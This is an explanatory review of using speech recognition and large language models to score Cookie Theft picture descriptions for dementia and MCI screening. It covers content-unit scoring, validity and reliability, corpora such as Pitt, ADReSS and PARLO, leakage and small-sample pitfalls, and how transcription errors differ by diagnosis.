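# Scoring Picture Descriptions with Language Models for Cognitive Screening: Validity, Reliability and Failure Modes

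## The picture description task and its use in cognitive screening

In a picture description task, a person says aloud everything they see happening in a drawing. Clinicians first used the task to examine people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, and later found that it also detects signs of dementia. Most use the Cookie Theft picture, a kitchen scene from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination. Harold Goodglass and Edith Kaplan published the first edition of the examination in 1972, according to Le Moyne College.

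Scoring a description by hand is slow. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* (Kleiman, 2026) reports about 50 hours of human labour for 25 recordings, including transcript checks, scoring by three independent raters and a meeting to settle their disagreements. Researchers are therefore trying to automate the work. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a large language model (LLM), a text-trained model that can follow written instructions, scores the transcript.

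### The scene and the instructions

The Cookie Theft picture is a black and white line drawing. A mother stands drying dishes, distracted, while the sink overflows onto the floor. Behind her, her son stands on a wobbly stool and steals cookies from a jar, and his sister holds out her hand for one. A curtained window above the sink looks onto a yard.

Researchers disagree about whether this drawing has any special merit. Cummings (2019), in *Describing the Cookie Theft picture*, argues that it is unusually sensitive to the communication problems of people with Alzheimer's disease. Ambadi, Basche and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Semantic Graphs From Picture Description*, see nothing particularly special in it and note that critics find it outdated and culturally narrow. They value it because the largest studies of Alzheimer's disease and dementia used it, leaving recordings to which new methods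 can be applied. Johns Hopkins' *New Cookie Theft Picture Description Scoresheet* accompanies a redrawn version, but most existing recordings are of people describing the original.

In the script from DementiaBank, a shared archive of speech recordings, the examiner says "Please tell me everything you see going on in this picture." The examiner rephrases the request after ten seconds of silence, and gives one more prompt if the speaker produces fewer than two utterances. DementiaBank also tells examiners to refer to the picture by number, not by name, which is sensible because the title mentions both the cookies and the theft. Protocols differ on when examiners should help. In the recordings used in *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia*, speakers had no time limit and could describe the picture in any order, and examiners stepped in when someone needed assistance or stopped before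 mentioning central details. Under either protocol, speakers who struggle will tend to get more help.

The script allows about three minutes, but most people use far less. The recordings in *Language Impairment in Alzheimer's Disease* averaged 71 seconds in English and 44 in French, so both manual and automated analyses have only roughly a minute of speech to use.

### What the task demands

A good description needs several abilities at once. The speaker has to find words such as "stool" and "curtains", look away from the boy to notice the water, and remember what they have already said. They also have to infer that the mother is unaware of the children, because the drawing doesn't show this directly. *Predicting MCI Status From Multimodal Language Data Using Cascaded Classifiers* lists the faculties involved in connected speech: semantic memory (knowing what things are and what they are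 called), working memory, attention, and the executive processes that plan and monitor.

This breadth makes the task sensitive, but it also makes a poor description hard to interpret. De Lira, Minett and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of word number and content in discourse of patients*, review the competing explanations for why people with Alzheimer's disease leave things out, and find them all plausible. Their knowledge of words may have decayed, they may be unable to access it, they may not recognise what they are looking at, or their attention may fail.

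The task makes little demand on memory for recent events because the picture stays in view. Researchers count this as an advantage because it removes one source of variation, but it also limits the task's use in screening. Trouble with recent memory is typically the first complaint in Alzheimer's disease, and a person whose memory alone has begun to fail could still describe the picture well.

### Scoring by hand

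The oldest approach is to count content units, which are the objects, people and actions in the picture that a speaker can be credited with mentioning. A widely used list, which Croisile and colleagues published in 1996, has 23 units: three people, two places, eleven objects and seven actions or attitudes.

Counting content units requires many rulings about what qualifies, which Kimberly Mueller's laboratory set out in *Content Information Units (Semantic Units) Coding Definitions* (2021). A scorer gives credit for "stool" but not for "chair", "ladder" or "footstool". "Lad" counts as the boy, but "kid" does not. Water "running out of the sink" counts as the overflow unit, but "flooding" does not. The rules are strictest where the speaker has to infer something. Saying that the mother doesn't notice the children earns a unit, while saying that she has her back to them earns nothing, although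 a viewer can check only the second statement against the drawing.

Lists also differ between studies. de Lira and colleagues used a list of 25 units that includes the faucet, the counter and the floor but not the dishcloth. Kleiman used 22 units and left out most judgements about emotion and intention, so his count gives less weight to inference. A score of 13 therefore means little unless the reader knows which list was used.

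*Connected speech as a marker of disease progression in autopsy-proven Alzheimer's disease* (Ahmed, Haigh and colleagues, 2013) divides the number of units by the number of words to get idea density, and by the recording's length in seconds to get efficiency. Both fall when a speaker talks a lot and conveys little. Clinicians also rate qualities that no checklist captures, such as whether the events come in a sensible order. For this they need a rubric with written definitions and severity levels for each quality.

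### Dementia, mild cognitive impairment and the short tests

*Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (US Preventive Services Task Force, 2020) defines dementia as a significant decline in one or more areas of thinking that interferes with a person's independence in daily life. Many diseases cause it. WHO's *Dementia* (2026) reports that 57 million people had dementia in 2021 and attributes 60–70% of cases to Alzheimer's disease.

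People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) have measurable cognitive decline but are still independent. Any speech score designed to detect MCI targets a label that many people will later lose. The USPSTF cites a review in which 32% of people with MCI developed dementia within five years, and other studies in which 10% to 40% returned to normal over about the same period.

Clinicians usually begin with a brief test. The best studied is the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), which has 11 items and a maximum score of 30, with higher scores being better. In the study by de Lira and colleagues, healthy volunteers averaged 27.6, patients with mild Alzheimer's disease 23.7 and those with moderate disease 15.7. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), another brief test, has been studied less. The USPSTF found 30 studies of the MMSE's accuracy and between two and nine for each of the other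 instruments with more than one study.

### What Alzheimer's disease changes in a description

The clearest change in people with Alzheimer's disease is that they leave out content. De Lira and colleagues compared 20 healthy adults with 15 patients who had mild Alzheimer's disease and 11 who had moderate disease. The groups mentioned an average of 13.7, 8.0 and 4.5 of the 25 units, respectively.

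The gap was much smaller in the larger sample of Ambadi and colleagues. After they adjusted for age, education and gender, the 1,116 unimpaired speakers named 13.1 of 23 units and the 233 impaired speakers named 11. Some of this difference may reflect where the speakers came from, since about nine in ten of the unimpaired speakers were from a Wisconsin study and about four in five of the impaired speakers were from Pittsburgh. Within the unimpaired group, people whose cognition was starting to decline named 12.8 units and stable people named 13.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

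The words also become vaguer. A speaker who says "he's up there getting those things and she wants one" has noticed the boy, the cookies and the girl but named none of them. Ahmed and colleagues followed nine patients from MCI to moderate Alzheimer's disease, with the diagnosis confirmed after death. In more than half of them, pronouns grew steadily more frequent, while content units and efficiency fell. Cummings describes the impairments as mostly pragmatic, meaning that they concern what a listener needs to follow the description.

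Impaired speakers in the study by Ambadi and colleagues returned an average of 4.2 times to something they had already mentioned, against 3.1 for the others, after adjustment for how many different units each person named. Espinoza and Martella (2026), in *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis*, reviewed 109 studies and reported shorter, simpler sentences and more pauses of over two seconds in Alzheimer's disease. Pauses are ambiguous evidence, though. *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults* mentions word retrieval, memory and planning as possible causes.

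All of this is much better established for dementia than for MCI. Mueller, Hermann and colleagues (2018) concluded from their review that picture description detects differences in many aspects of language, but that researchers would need to know more about the subtle early changes to use it as a screening tool. Eight years later, Espinoza and Martella still cite accuracies of 0.71 to 0.80 for distinguishing MCI from healthy ageing, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for Alzheimer's disease.

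### Screening, diagnosis and two kinds of error

Screening means testing people who have no recognised signs of a condition to decide who should have a proper examination. Diagnosis follows from that examination, which for dementia can include blood tests, brain imaging and a full neuropsychological assessment. The USPSTF states that the brief tests are not intended to diagnose MCI or dementia. It also found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older adults. It is revisiting the question and published its *Final Research Plan* in June 2025.

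A screening test can miss someone who is impaired or flag someone who is healthy. Sensitivity is the share of impaired people the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people it flags, which equals one minus specificity.

The USPSTF pooled 14 studies of the MMSE and reports a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.90 for dementia at a cut-off of 23 or 24 points. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have dementia, which is close to the American rate for ages 75 to 84.

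| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| No dementia | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The test flags 89 of the 100 people with dementia, a sensitivity of 89%, and gives a negative result to 810 of the 900 people without it, a specificity of 90%. The other 90 people without dementia are flagged incorrectly, a false positive rate of 10%. About half of the 179 people flagged therefore do not have dementia, even though sensitivity and specificity are both around 90%. The share of flagged people who do have dementia, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common dementia is among the people tested.

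### The automated pipeline

An automated version of the task has five steps.

1. **Record.** An examiner or an app gives the instruction and captures the speech.
2. **Transcribe.** Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the recording into text. Developers track its mistakes with the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number actually spoken.
3. **Score.** An LLM receives the transcript and returns a count of content units, a set of severity ratings or a direct guess at the diagnosis.
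4. **Compare with a cut-off.** Software turns the score into one of two results, flagged or cleared. Moving the cut-off to catch more impaired people also flags more healthy ones.
5. **Refer.** A flagged person goes on to a clinician for diagnosis.

An error at one step of this chain can affect the steps after it. If the speech recogniser drops the word "stool", the speaker loses credit for a content unit they mentioned. Kleiman found that the recogniser also added repetitions such as "the boy the boy the boy the boy", which look like a symptom in the transcript. He corrected such errors by hand and deleted the examiner's speech, two safeguards that a fully automatic system would have to replace or do without. The last step can fail for reasons unrelated to software. In the one screening trial that USPSTF found, which used conventional tests, 66% of the people who screened positive refused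 the diagnostic assessment.

Prompting an LLM means giving it written instructions and the material to work on. A different prompt produces different output without changing the model. Kleiman's prompt described the task as examining a transcript of a picture description, then listed 22 true-or-false questions, one per content unit. The model had to explain each answer in a sentence or two before giving it. In some runs, the prompt also included two sample transcripts with answers to the questions that people often misread.

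Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, asked language models for judgements rather than checklist ticks. Their prompt described the picture, defined seven abilities, such as clear use of pronouns and logical ordering of events, and requested a severity rating from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) for each, supported by quotations from the transcript. The models worked from text alone, so anything audible had to be written into the transcript. Otherwise, a hesitant speaker and a fluent one who chose the same words would look identical. Xu and colleagues marked silences in the machine transcripts as short (one to three seconds), medium (three to five) or long.

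### Validity and reliability

A score is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure, which here is cognition. It is reliable if repeated measurement gives the same score when nothing relevant has changed, but a reliable score is not necessarily valid.

A program that counts the words in a transcript is perfectly reliable because it returns the same number every time, but word count fails as a measure of how far Alzheimer's disease has advanced. De Lira and colleagues found that patients with moderate disease spoke about as many words as those with mild disease, although the moderate group scored eight points lower on the MMSE and conveyed much less. Word count also rose by about four words with each extra year of schooling.

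LLM scores need the same scrutiny. The same prompt can give different answers on different runs, so researchers repeat the scoring and report how well the runs agree. They often use an intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Kleiman found that three runs of one model agreed much more closely than three human raters did. But three runs of one model are more like one rater scoring three times than three separate raters, and the scores will also agree if the model misreads the same phrase in the same way each time. Only a comparison with a reference standard, the diagnosis or rating taken as correct, can reveal such mistakes.

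Scoring the same transcript twice also doesn't measure how much a speaker's performance varies. Ahmed and colleagues compared descriptions from 15 patients with mild cognitive impairment with new ones recorded about eleven months later, when every patient met the criteria for Alzheimer's disease. A fifth of the original abnormalities had vanished, and the researchers suspect influences other than language. Even a perfectly consistent scorer would have recorded those improvements while the patients' disease was getting worse.

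## Choosing recordings and diagnoses to validate against

To validate a speech score, researchers need recordings of people whose cognitive state is already known by other means. Recruiting and diagnosing several hundred people is expensive, so most researchers use an existing corpus and accept its labels. The corpus's mix of patients and controls also affects the accuracy they report.

### What can serve as the reference standard

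Most corpora rely on a clinical diagnosis. *The Natural History of Alzheimer's Disease* (Becker, Boller and colleagues, 1994) describes the diagnoses behind the Pitt corpus, the DementiaBank collection of Cookie Theft recordings that most published systems use. Each volunteer had medical, neurological and psychiatric examinations, blood tests and a brain scan. Patients needed a history of progressive decline in thinking and daily functioning, an abnormal mental status examination, and no other condition that could explain the decline. The team followed people for up to five years and removed 16 of the 204 original patients because later clinical evidence suggested they did not have pure Alzheimer's disease.

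Autopsies give some idea of how often such diagnoses are right. Of the 50 patients whose brains the team examined, 43 (86%) had definite Alzheimer's disease, and the figure rises to 91% after allowing for what clinicians learned during follow-up. Four of the other seven had a different brain disease, and three had no distinctive changes. These errors matter more for a score meant to detect Alzheimer's disease specifically than for one that only has to detect impairment. Autopsies of diagnosed patients can't show how many cases the clinicians missed.

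A neuropsychological battery is a longer set of tests covering memory, language, attention and other abilities. Becker and colleagues counted the areas in which each person fell below the normal range. Impairment in at least two of six areas identified 98.8% of the patients with Alzheimer's disease and correctly excluded 98.3% of the controls. These figures overstate the battery's accuracy, because the team derived most of its cut-offs from the same controls. A battery also can't establish the cause of the impairment. Of the 23 patients whom the team excluded from the final Alzheimer's group, 15 also met the criterion. Batteries usually include naming and word-fluency tests, so a speech score may agree with a battery partly because both measure word finding.

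The MMSE is much quicker, and its numeric score lets researchers test whether a speech score tracks severity, but it misses some people in early decline. Six of the Pittsburgh patients scored above 26 out of 30. Four of them were impaired in at least two areas of the battery, and the other two, who had perfect MMSE scores, declined sharply over the following years.

Biomarkers are physical signs of Alzheimer's disease, such as amyloid and tau proteins in spinal fluid or changes on a brain scan. They help confirm that the disease is causing someone's symptoms, but they don't measure how well the person thinks, and the proteins can build up for years before symptoms appear. A biomarker is therefore a better standard than a diagnosis or cognitive test battery for a score meant to detect the disease, but a worse one for a score meant to detect impairment.

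### When the MMSE helped to set the label

Researchers often support a new score by showing that it separates patients from controls and that it correlates with the MMSE. If the diagnoses were based partly on the MMSE, the second finding follows partly from the first, because the groups differ on the MMSE by construction and any score that separates them will correlate with it.

It is unclear how far this applies to Pitt. Kleiman found a large MMSE difference between his patients and controls, and called it unsurprising because the MMSE had determined the diagnosis. Becker and colleagues mention "an abnormal mental status examination" without naming the test, and say that neuropsychological results were not selection criteria, although they required an MMSE score above 10 for entry.

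Even with an independent diagnosis, pooling two very different groups inflates the correlation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the four models that Xu and colleagues tried on Pitt. Its rating of how poorly speakers picked out the important content correlated with the MMSE at −0.65. A rating that separated the groups equally well but contained no information about severity within either group would still correlate at about −0.35. Removing the gap between the groups leaves a correlation of roughly −0.5, so the rating does seem to track severity, but the published figure overstates how closely.

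Researchers can avoid most of this problem by reporting the correlation among patients alone, or by using a cognitive test that played no part in the diagnosis. The problem is worst when the MMSE is the label. The 2022 data challenge at W3PHIAI, a health AI workshop, let teams label Pitt recordings by MMSE score. The suggested ranges were above 24 for healthy people, 21 to 24 for possible MCI and 21 or less for moderate dementia. A speech score validated against those labels can at best reproduce the MMSE, including its mistakes.

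### The main corpora

| Corpus | Described in | Language | Impaired | Healthy | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 1994 (recorded 1983–88) | English | 208 with dementia | 104 | Clinical diagnosis |
| ADReSS | 2020 | English | 78 with Alzheimer's | 78 | Taken from Pitt |
| ADReSSo | 2021 | English | 122 with Alzheimer's | 115 | Taken from Pitt |
| W-ADRC | 2026 | English | 49, mostly mild | 184 | Clinical diagnosis |
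| PARLO | 2026 | German | 59 with MCI, 66 with dementia | 83 | Diagnosis with biomarkers; test battery for controls |
| PREPARE | 2025 | English, Spanish, Mandarin | 268 with MCI, 650 with Alzheimer's | 1,140 | Clinical diagnoses from ten corpora |

The Pitt figures come from TalkBank, the archive that includes DementiaBank. TalkBank also lists 85 people with an unknown diagnosis. Published studies rarely use exactly these people. W3PHIAI describes the usual selection as 99 controls and 169 people with possible or probable Alzheimer's disease. *Beyond Individual Features* analyses 552 transcripts from 292 people, while Xu and colleagues kept only recordings with an MMSE score, which left 459 from 287 people. Definitions of "impaired" vary too. Xu and colleagues put everyone not labelled as a control into the clinical group, and *The Optimization of a Natural Language Processing Approach for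 the Automatic Detection* reports that the corpus includes samples from people with vascular dementia and MCI. Two papers that report accuracy "on Pitt" may therefore differ in whom they tested and how they labelled them.

Luz, Haider and colleagues built the ADReSS benchmark, described in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2020), to make results comparable. They selected equal numbers of patients and controls, matched them on age and sex, and fixed a training set of 108 people and a test set of 48. They also reduced background noise, evened out the volume and supplied manual transcripts. *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2021) introduced ADReSSo, which leaves out the transcripts so that entrants have to work from the audio. The paper first reported 242 recordings, a figure since corrected to 237, with 166 for training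 and 71 for testing. ADReSSo also has another 105 recordings, of word-fluency tasks rather than picture descriptions, for predicting decline, which the organisers define as losing at least five MMSE points in two years.

Because both benchmarks come from Pitt, good results on Pitt and the two benchmarks are not independent confirmations. Xu and colleagues found that all but one of the ADReSS recordings were also among those they had selected from Pitt.

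Neither benchmark matches people on education, which affects how they describe pictures. *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2023), which describes a later challenge in the series, argues that matching on education is unnecessary because education correlates with age and gender. But matching on age and gender removes only the part of an education gap that those two explain.

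The W-ADRC recordings come from the Wisconsin Alzheimer's Disease Research Center and are clearer than Pitt's. They contain protected health information, so Xu and colleagues could score them only with a small model on their own computers. The separate but similarly named Wisconsin Longitudinal Study followed people who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957 and added the Cookie Theft task in 2011. It has no public diagnoses, so researchers who use it for controls have to infer who was healthy from other information, such as how many animals a person could name in a minute.

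PARLO has the most thoroughly documented diagnoses of the six. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (Braun, Witzl and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of 208 people at nine German memory clinics, all made on the same model of iPad. Patients met research criteria for Alzheimer's disease and had spinal fluid and imaging results on file, while controls had to score within normal limits on a standard test battery. The picture is a mountain scene, so content-unit lists for the Cookie Theft don't apply. Participants later described the scene from memory, which adds a test of recent memory that ordinary picture description lacks.

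PREPARE, a challenge run by the US National Institute on Aging, has by far the most people but is poorly suited to validating picture description. Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice of Equity*, report that the organisers cut every recording to at most 30 seconds, less than half the length of an average English description. Education data are missing for about 35% of people. The data also don't show which task each person was doing, so Zolnoori, Azadmaleki and colleagues (2025), in *National Institute on Aging PREPARE Challenge*, used an LLM to infer it from the transcripts. They found that all the Spanish speakers were reading sentences aloud and that 22 clips contained only the clinician's voice. All 43 Mandarin speakers had MCI, so a model could classify them correctly just by recognising the language. DrivenData acknowledges in its *Problem description* for entrants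 that language, corpus and diagnosis are correlated.

### Severe cases and very healthy controls

Xu and colleagues give the characteristics of the people in their two samples:

| | Pitt, impaired | Pitt, control | W-ADRC, impaired | W-ADRC, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 191 | 96 | 49 | 184 |
| Mean age | 71.0 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 67.8 |
| Mean years of education | 12.3 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
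| Mean MMSE | 19.7 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 29.5 |

The Pitt groups differ by more than nine MMSE points, and the Wisconsin groups by fewer than four. *Early Dementia Detection Using Multiple Spontaneous Speech Prompts* (2024) describes DementiaBank's patients as mostly at late stages of Alzheimer's disease, which makes them relatively easy to tell from controls.

A test's sensitivity can change with the mix of mild and severe cases in the sample. Suppose a test detects 95% of people with moderate dementia but only 60% of people with mild impairment. If four out of five patients in a sample have moderate dementia, the test's sensitivity is 88%. If four out of five have mild impairment, as might happen in screening, it falls to 67%.

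Very healthy controls inflate specificity in the same way. Becker and colleagues excluded people with a history of stroke, epilepsy, heavy drinking or major psychiatric illness, and their remaining controls all scored at least 26 on the MMSE. Braun and colleagues excluded people with signs of depression and accepted only controls with no complaints about their own thinking. These exclusions make sense in a study of Alzheimer's disease, but many of the excluded people would take the test in a real screening programme, and some would describe the picture poorly for reasons other than dementia.

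Researchers who want milder cases will find few in Pitt. *Speech silence character as a diagnostic biomarker of early cognitive decline* found 20 usable recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease and MMSE scores above 24. *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks* (2026) drops speakers who score below 10, but that removes only the most severe cases. A better option is a corpus that includes people with MCI, such as PARLO or the Chinese and English picture descriptions in *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English* (2024). Whichever corpus they choose, researchers should report sensitivity separately for mild and severe cases.

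The Pitt patients and controls also differ in age and education, which makes them easier to tell apart for reasons unrelated to disease. If ages are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen patient from the Xu sample will be older than a randomly chosen control about 74% of the time. A model that detected only age from speech would therefore seem moderately good at detecting dementia. Xu and colleagues adjusted their ratings for age, gender and education before comparing the groups. Another useful check is how well age and education alone predict the diagnosis, and how much the speech score improves that prediction.

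### Keeping each speaker on one side of the split

Developers fit a model on a training set and measure its accuracy on a separate test set. In Pitt, many people returned for yearly visits. W3PHIAI counts 242 recordings from the 99 controls and 257 from the 169 patients. If a developer assigns recordings to the two sets at random, many speakers will end up in both.

If recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test sets, a model can score well without detecting impairment. Suppose a woman with dementia calls the stool "that ladder thing" every year. A model trained on her first recording, labelled "dementia", can classify her second correctly by recognising the phrase, or her voice if it works from audio. Neither would help it classify a new patient. In their ADReSS paper, Luz and colleagues criticised earlier studies of the Pitt corpus for allowing this overlap, and included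 only one recording per person in their own dataset.

Other researchers keep only the first recording from each person, as in *Language Abnormalities in Alzheimer’s Disease Arise from Reduced Informativeness*. Keeping every recording preserves more data, but all of a person's recordings then have to go into the same set. Repeat recordings also add less information than new people do, so a confidence interval should reflect the number of speakers.

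Researchers also have to decide how to handle people whose diagnosis changes. According to W3PHIAI, 10 of the 99 controls later received a dementia-related diagnosis. Xu and colleagues put anyone who changed from control to patient in the clinical group only, and discarded their earlier recordings. This prevents the same speaker from appearing under both labels, but it removes some of the controls who are hardest to classify, people who may have been in the earliest stages of decline.

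LLM prompts can also cause leakage, because the examples in them work much like training data. Xu and colleagues gave their models five example descriptions from DementiaBank and excluded those recordings from every evaluation. Two of the five were in the ADReSS training set. Developers who try several prompts should choose between them without looking at the test results.

### How much a small test set can show

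Using Claude's ratings, Xu and colleagues reached 85% accuracy on the ADReSS test set, or 41 of 48 people. A different 48 people would probably have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the one observed. The Wilson method, which works well for small samples, calculates it as

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

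where $p$ is the observed accuracy (41/48), $n$ is the number of people (48) and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 73% to 93%.

Sensitivity and specificity are more uncertain, because each depends on only half the test set. The published precision and recall imply that the system correctly classified 19 of the 24 patients and 22 of the 24 controls. That is a sensitivity of 79% (interval about 60% to 91%) and a specificity of 92% (about 74% to 98%).

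Small differences in accuracy between systems mean little on small test sets. Xu and colleagues note that their 85% exceeds the 81.3% in earlier LLM studies, but the difference is two people. Estimating an accuracy of around 85% to within five percentage points takes about 200 test speakers, and estimating sensitivity that precisely takes about 200 impaired speakers. The ADReSSo test set has 71 people, which gives a margin of about eight points.

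Reusing a test set makes the best results look better than they are. Luz and colleagues report that 34 teams took part in the ADReSS challenge and that the best system reached 89.6% accuracy, or 43 of 48 speakers. If all 34 teams had built systems with a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors were independent, there would still be nearly a 90% chance that at least one got 43 or more right. Real systems tend to fail on the same speakers, so luck probably has a smaller effect, but a winning score on 48 people is still likely to fall when the system is tested on new ones.

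## Turning the recording into a transcript

Pitt and ADReSS come with transcripts that people typed from the recordings, but a screening system has to make its own. A language model that scores text can use only what the transcript preserves. Most recent studies use Whisper, an open speech recogniser that OpenAI released in several sizes.

### From sound to text

The software first runs a voice activity detector, which marks the stretches that contain speech so that the recogniser doesn't have to process long silences and background noise. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, compared three ways of passing those stretches to the recogniser, using recordings of a German test of memory and attention. Joining them into one file preserves context but can create odd sounds where two pieces meet. Transcribing each piece separately keeps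 the timing exact but loses the context. The third method is a compromise that gives the recogniser the text of earlier pieces before each new one. No method worked best on every task. Joining the pieces also deletes the pauses between them, so software that scores hesitation in picture descriptions has to keep the original times.

The next step is diarization, or working out who is speaking when. The recording includes the examiner's instruction and prompts, but only the patient's words should count. Researchers often avoid this problem. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Manual Transcripts*, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Useful Blunders*, removed the examiner's speech using the timings in DementiaBank's manual transcripts. Their error rates therefore exclude mistakes in separating the speakers, which can occur in new recordings that have no such timings. Xu and colleagues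 came closer to real use by running raw recordings through WhisperX, a version of Whisper that labels the speakers and timestamps each word.

The recogniser, Whisper, then predicts the text piece by piece from the sound and the text it has already produced. Using the earlier text helps with unclear words, but it can also lead Whisper to write what a speaker would plausibly have said instead of what they did say. Whisper handles 30 seconds of audio at a time, so an English description of average length (71 seconds) takes three passes.

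Finally, the software marks pauses by measuring the gap between the end of one word and the start of the next. Whisper's word times are imprecise around hesitations, which makes the gaps imprecise too. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) traces the problem to the way Whisper divides text into units, and introduces a modified version with more precise times. Omitted fillers also distort the gaps. If a speaker is silent for 0.7 seconds, says "um" for 0.5 and is silent for another 0.7, neither silence reaches the one-second threshold that Xu and colleagues used. If the recogniser omits the "um", the software records a single pause of 1.9 seconds.

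### Counting word errors

To calculate the word error rate (WER), software lines up the automatic transcript with a manual one and counts the differences:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number of deleted words, $I$ the number of inserted words and $N$ the number of words in the manual transcript.

Suppose a speaker says "the boy is standing on a wobbly stool" and the recogniser writes "the boy standing on a wobbly wobbly school". It deleted "is", inserted a second "wobbly" and substituted "school" for "stool". That makes three errors in eight spoken words, a word error rate of 37.5%.

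The word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of words that nobody said. In Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment*, the WER reached 123% when patients counted symbols on a page. Many counted silently, and Whisper filled the long pauses with invented text.

### Why the error rate doesn't predict the scoring error

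WER treats all words alike, but a scoring method does not. Here are two transcripts of the same invented sentence:

| | Text | WER | Credit for "cookie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | um the girl wants a cookie from him | | Yes |
| Transcript A | the girl wants a cookie from him | 12.5% | Yes |
| Transcript B | um the girl wants a from him | 12.5% | No |

Each transcript has one deletion in eight words. Transcript A gives the correct number of content units, while Transcript B undercounts by one. Only Transcript A distorts a rating of hesitancy, because it makes the speaker seem more fluent than they were.

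Real recordings also show that word error rate (WER) alone does not determine how accurate the scores are. In the PARLO corpus, Whisper's WER was 17.6% when people named drawings and 17.7% when they listed animals. Braun and colleagues scored both tasks from automatic and manual transcripts, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92 for the drawings and 0.99 for the animals. The counting task is a more extreme case. The large Whisper model had a higher WER than the small one (123% against 103%), but its transcripts gave more accurate scores, with a typical error of 8 seconds instead of 13. The score depends only on when the patient says the last expected number, so most of the words Whisper invented did not affect it.

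*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed analysis of recognition errors in picture descriptions. Its recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 33.9% on the ADReSS test set, yet a classifier labelled 88% of speakers correctly with either automatic or manual transcripts. For the 40 of 48 speakers who received the same result from both transcripts, words that name things in the picture, such as "cookie" and "sink", had a WER of only 14.3% and accounted for 9% of all errors. Common function words such as "the" and "is" accounted for 60%.

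This result may not carry over to other systems. Kang and colleagues had adapted their recogniser to the Pitt corpus, where people often say "cookie" and "sink", and a general-purpose recogniser may do worse on those words. Their classifier was also not very sensitive to missing words. When the researchers deleted picture words from the manual transcripts of healthy speakers, the average result moved to the dementia side only after about 70% of those words were gone. A content-unit count is more sensitive because losing even one word can lower it.

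The type of transcription error also affects dementia detection. In *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019) added controlled numbers of artificial errors to transcripts. Deletions harmed detection most, because they disrupted measures of sentence complexity and of the description's coherence.

### Error rates by diagnosis

Recognisers make more mistakes with people who have dementia. These are the PARLO error rates for picture description:

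| | Healthy | MCI | Dementia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (large-v3) | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Parakeet | 7.8% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 11.7% |
| OWSM | 13.4% | 15.9% | 26.4% | 18.5% |

Parakeet, from NVIDIA, and OWSM are also open recognisers.

Whisper's error rate was 2.4 times as high for people with dementia as for healthy speakers. The ratio was 2.2 for Parakeet and just under 2 for OWSM. Automatic transcripts will therefore tend to lower content counts most for people with dementia, which can exaggerate the difference between the groups.

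Differences in what people choose to say don't fully explain the gap. When PARLO participants read the same printed story aloud, Whisper's WER was 5.0% for healthy speakers and 15.2% for those with dementia. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, found a similar gap among 83 older adults reading commands to a voice assistant. Loudness, voice quality and the proportion of silence predicted the errors, and the gap was smaller with a larger Whisper model. Unlike in PARLO, error rates were no higher for people with MCI than for healthy speakers.

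Error rates from one corpus are a poor guide to error rates on another. Liu and colleagues ran the same large Whisper model on ADReSS and got a WER of 46.0%, nearly four times the PARLO figure. The ADReSS recordings date from the 1980s, while the PARLO team recorded on iPads in quiet rooms. The two studies probably also counted errors differently. Braun and colleagues standardised fillers before comparing the PARLO transcripts, so a missing "um" may not have counted as an error.

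### Fillers and repetitions tidied away

OpenAI designed Whisper to produce clean, readable text, which is useful for subtitles but removes evidence of hesitation. *WhisperD* (Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons, 2025) measured this loss in the speech of people with dementia. Whisper's medium-sized model kept only 4% of the "uh"s and "um"s in the test set. It sometimes merged a filler with the next word, transcribing "uh distinct" as "staked", and it produced no text when a person spoke very quietly.

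The researchers then fine-tuned Whisper (continued its training) on 11.4 hours of speech, mostly from DementiaBank, with the fillers written out. They tested the models on speakers who were not in the training data.

| Model | WER before | WER after | Fillers kept before | Fillers kept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 48% | 28% | 5% | 72% |
| Medium | 39% | 24% | 4% | 70% |

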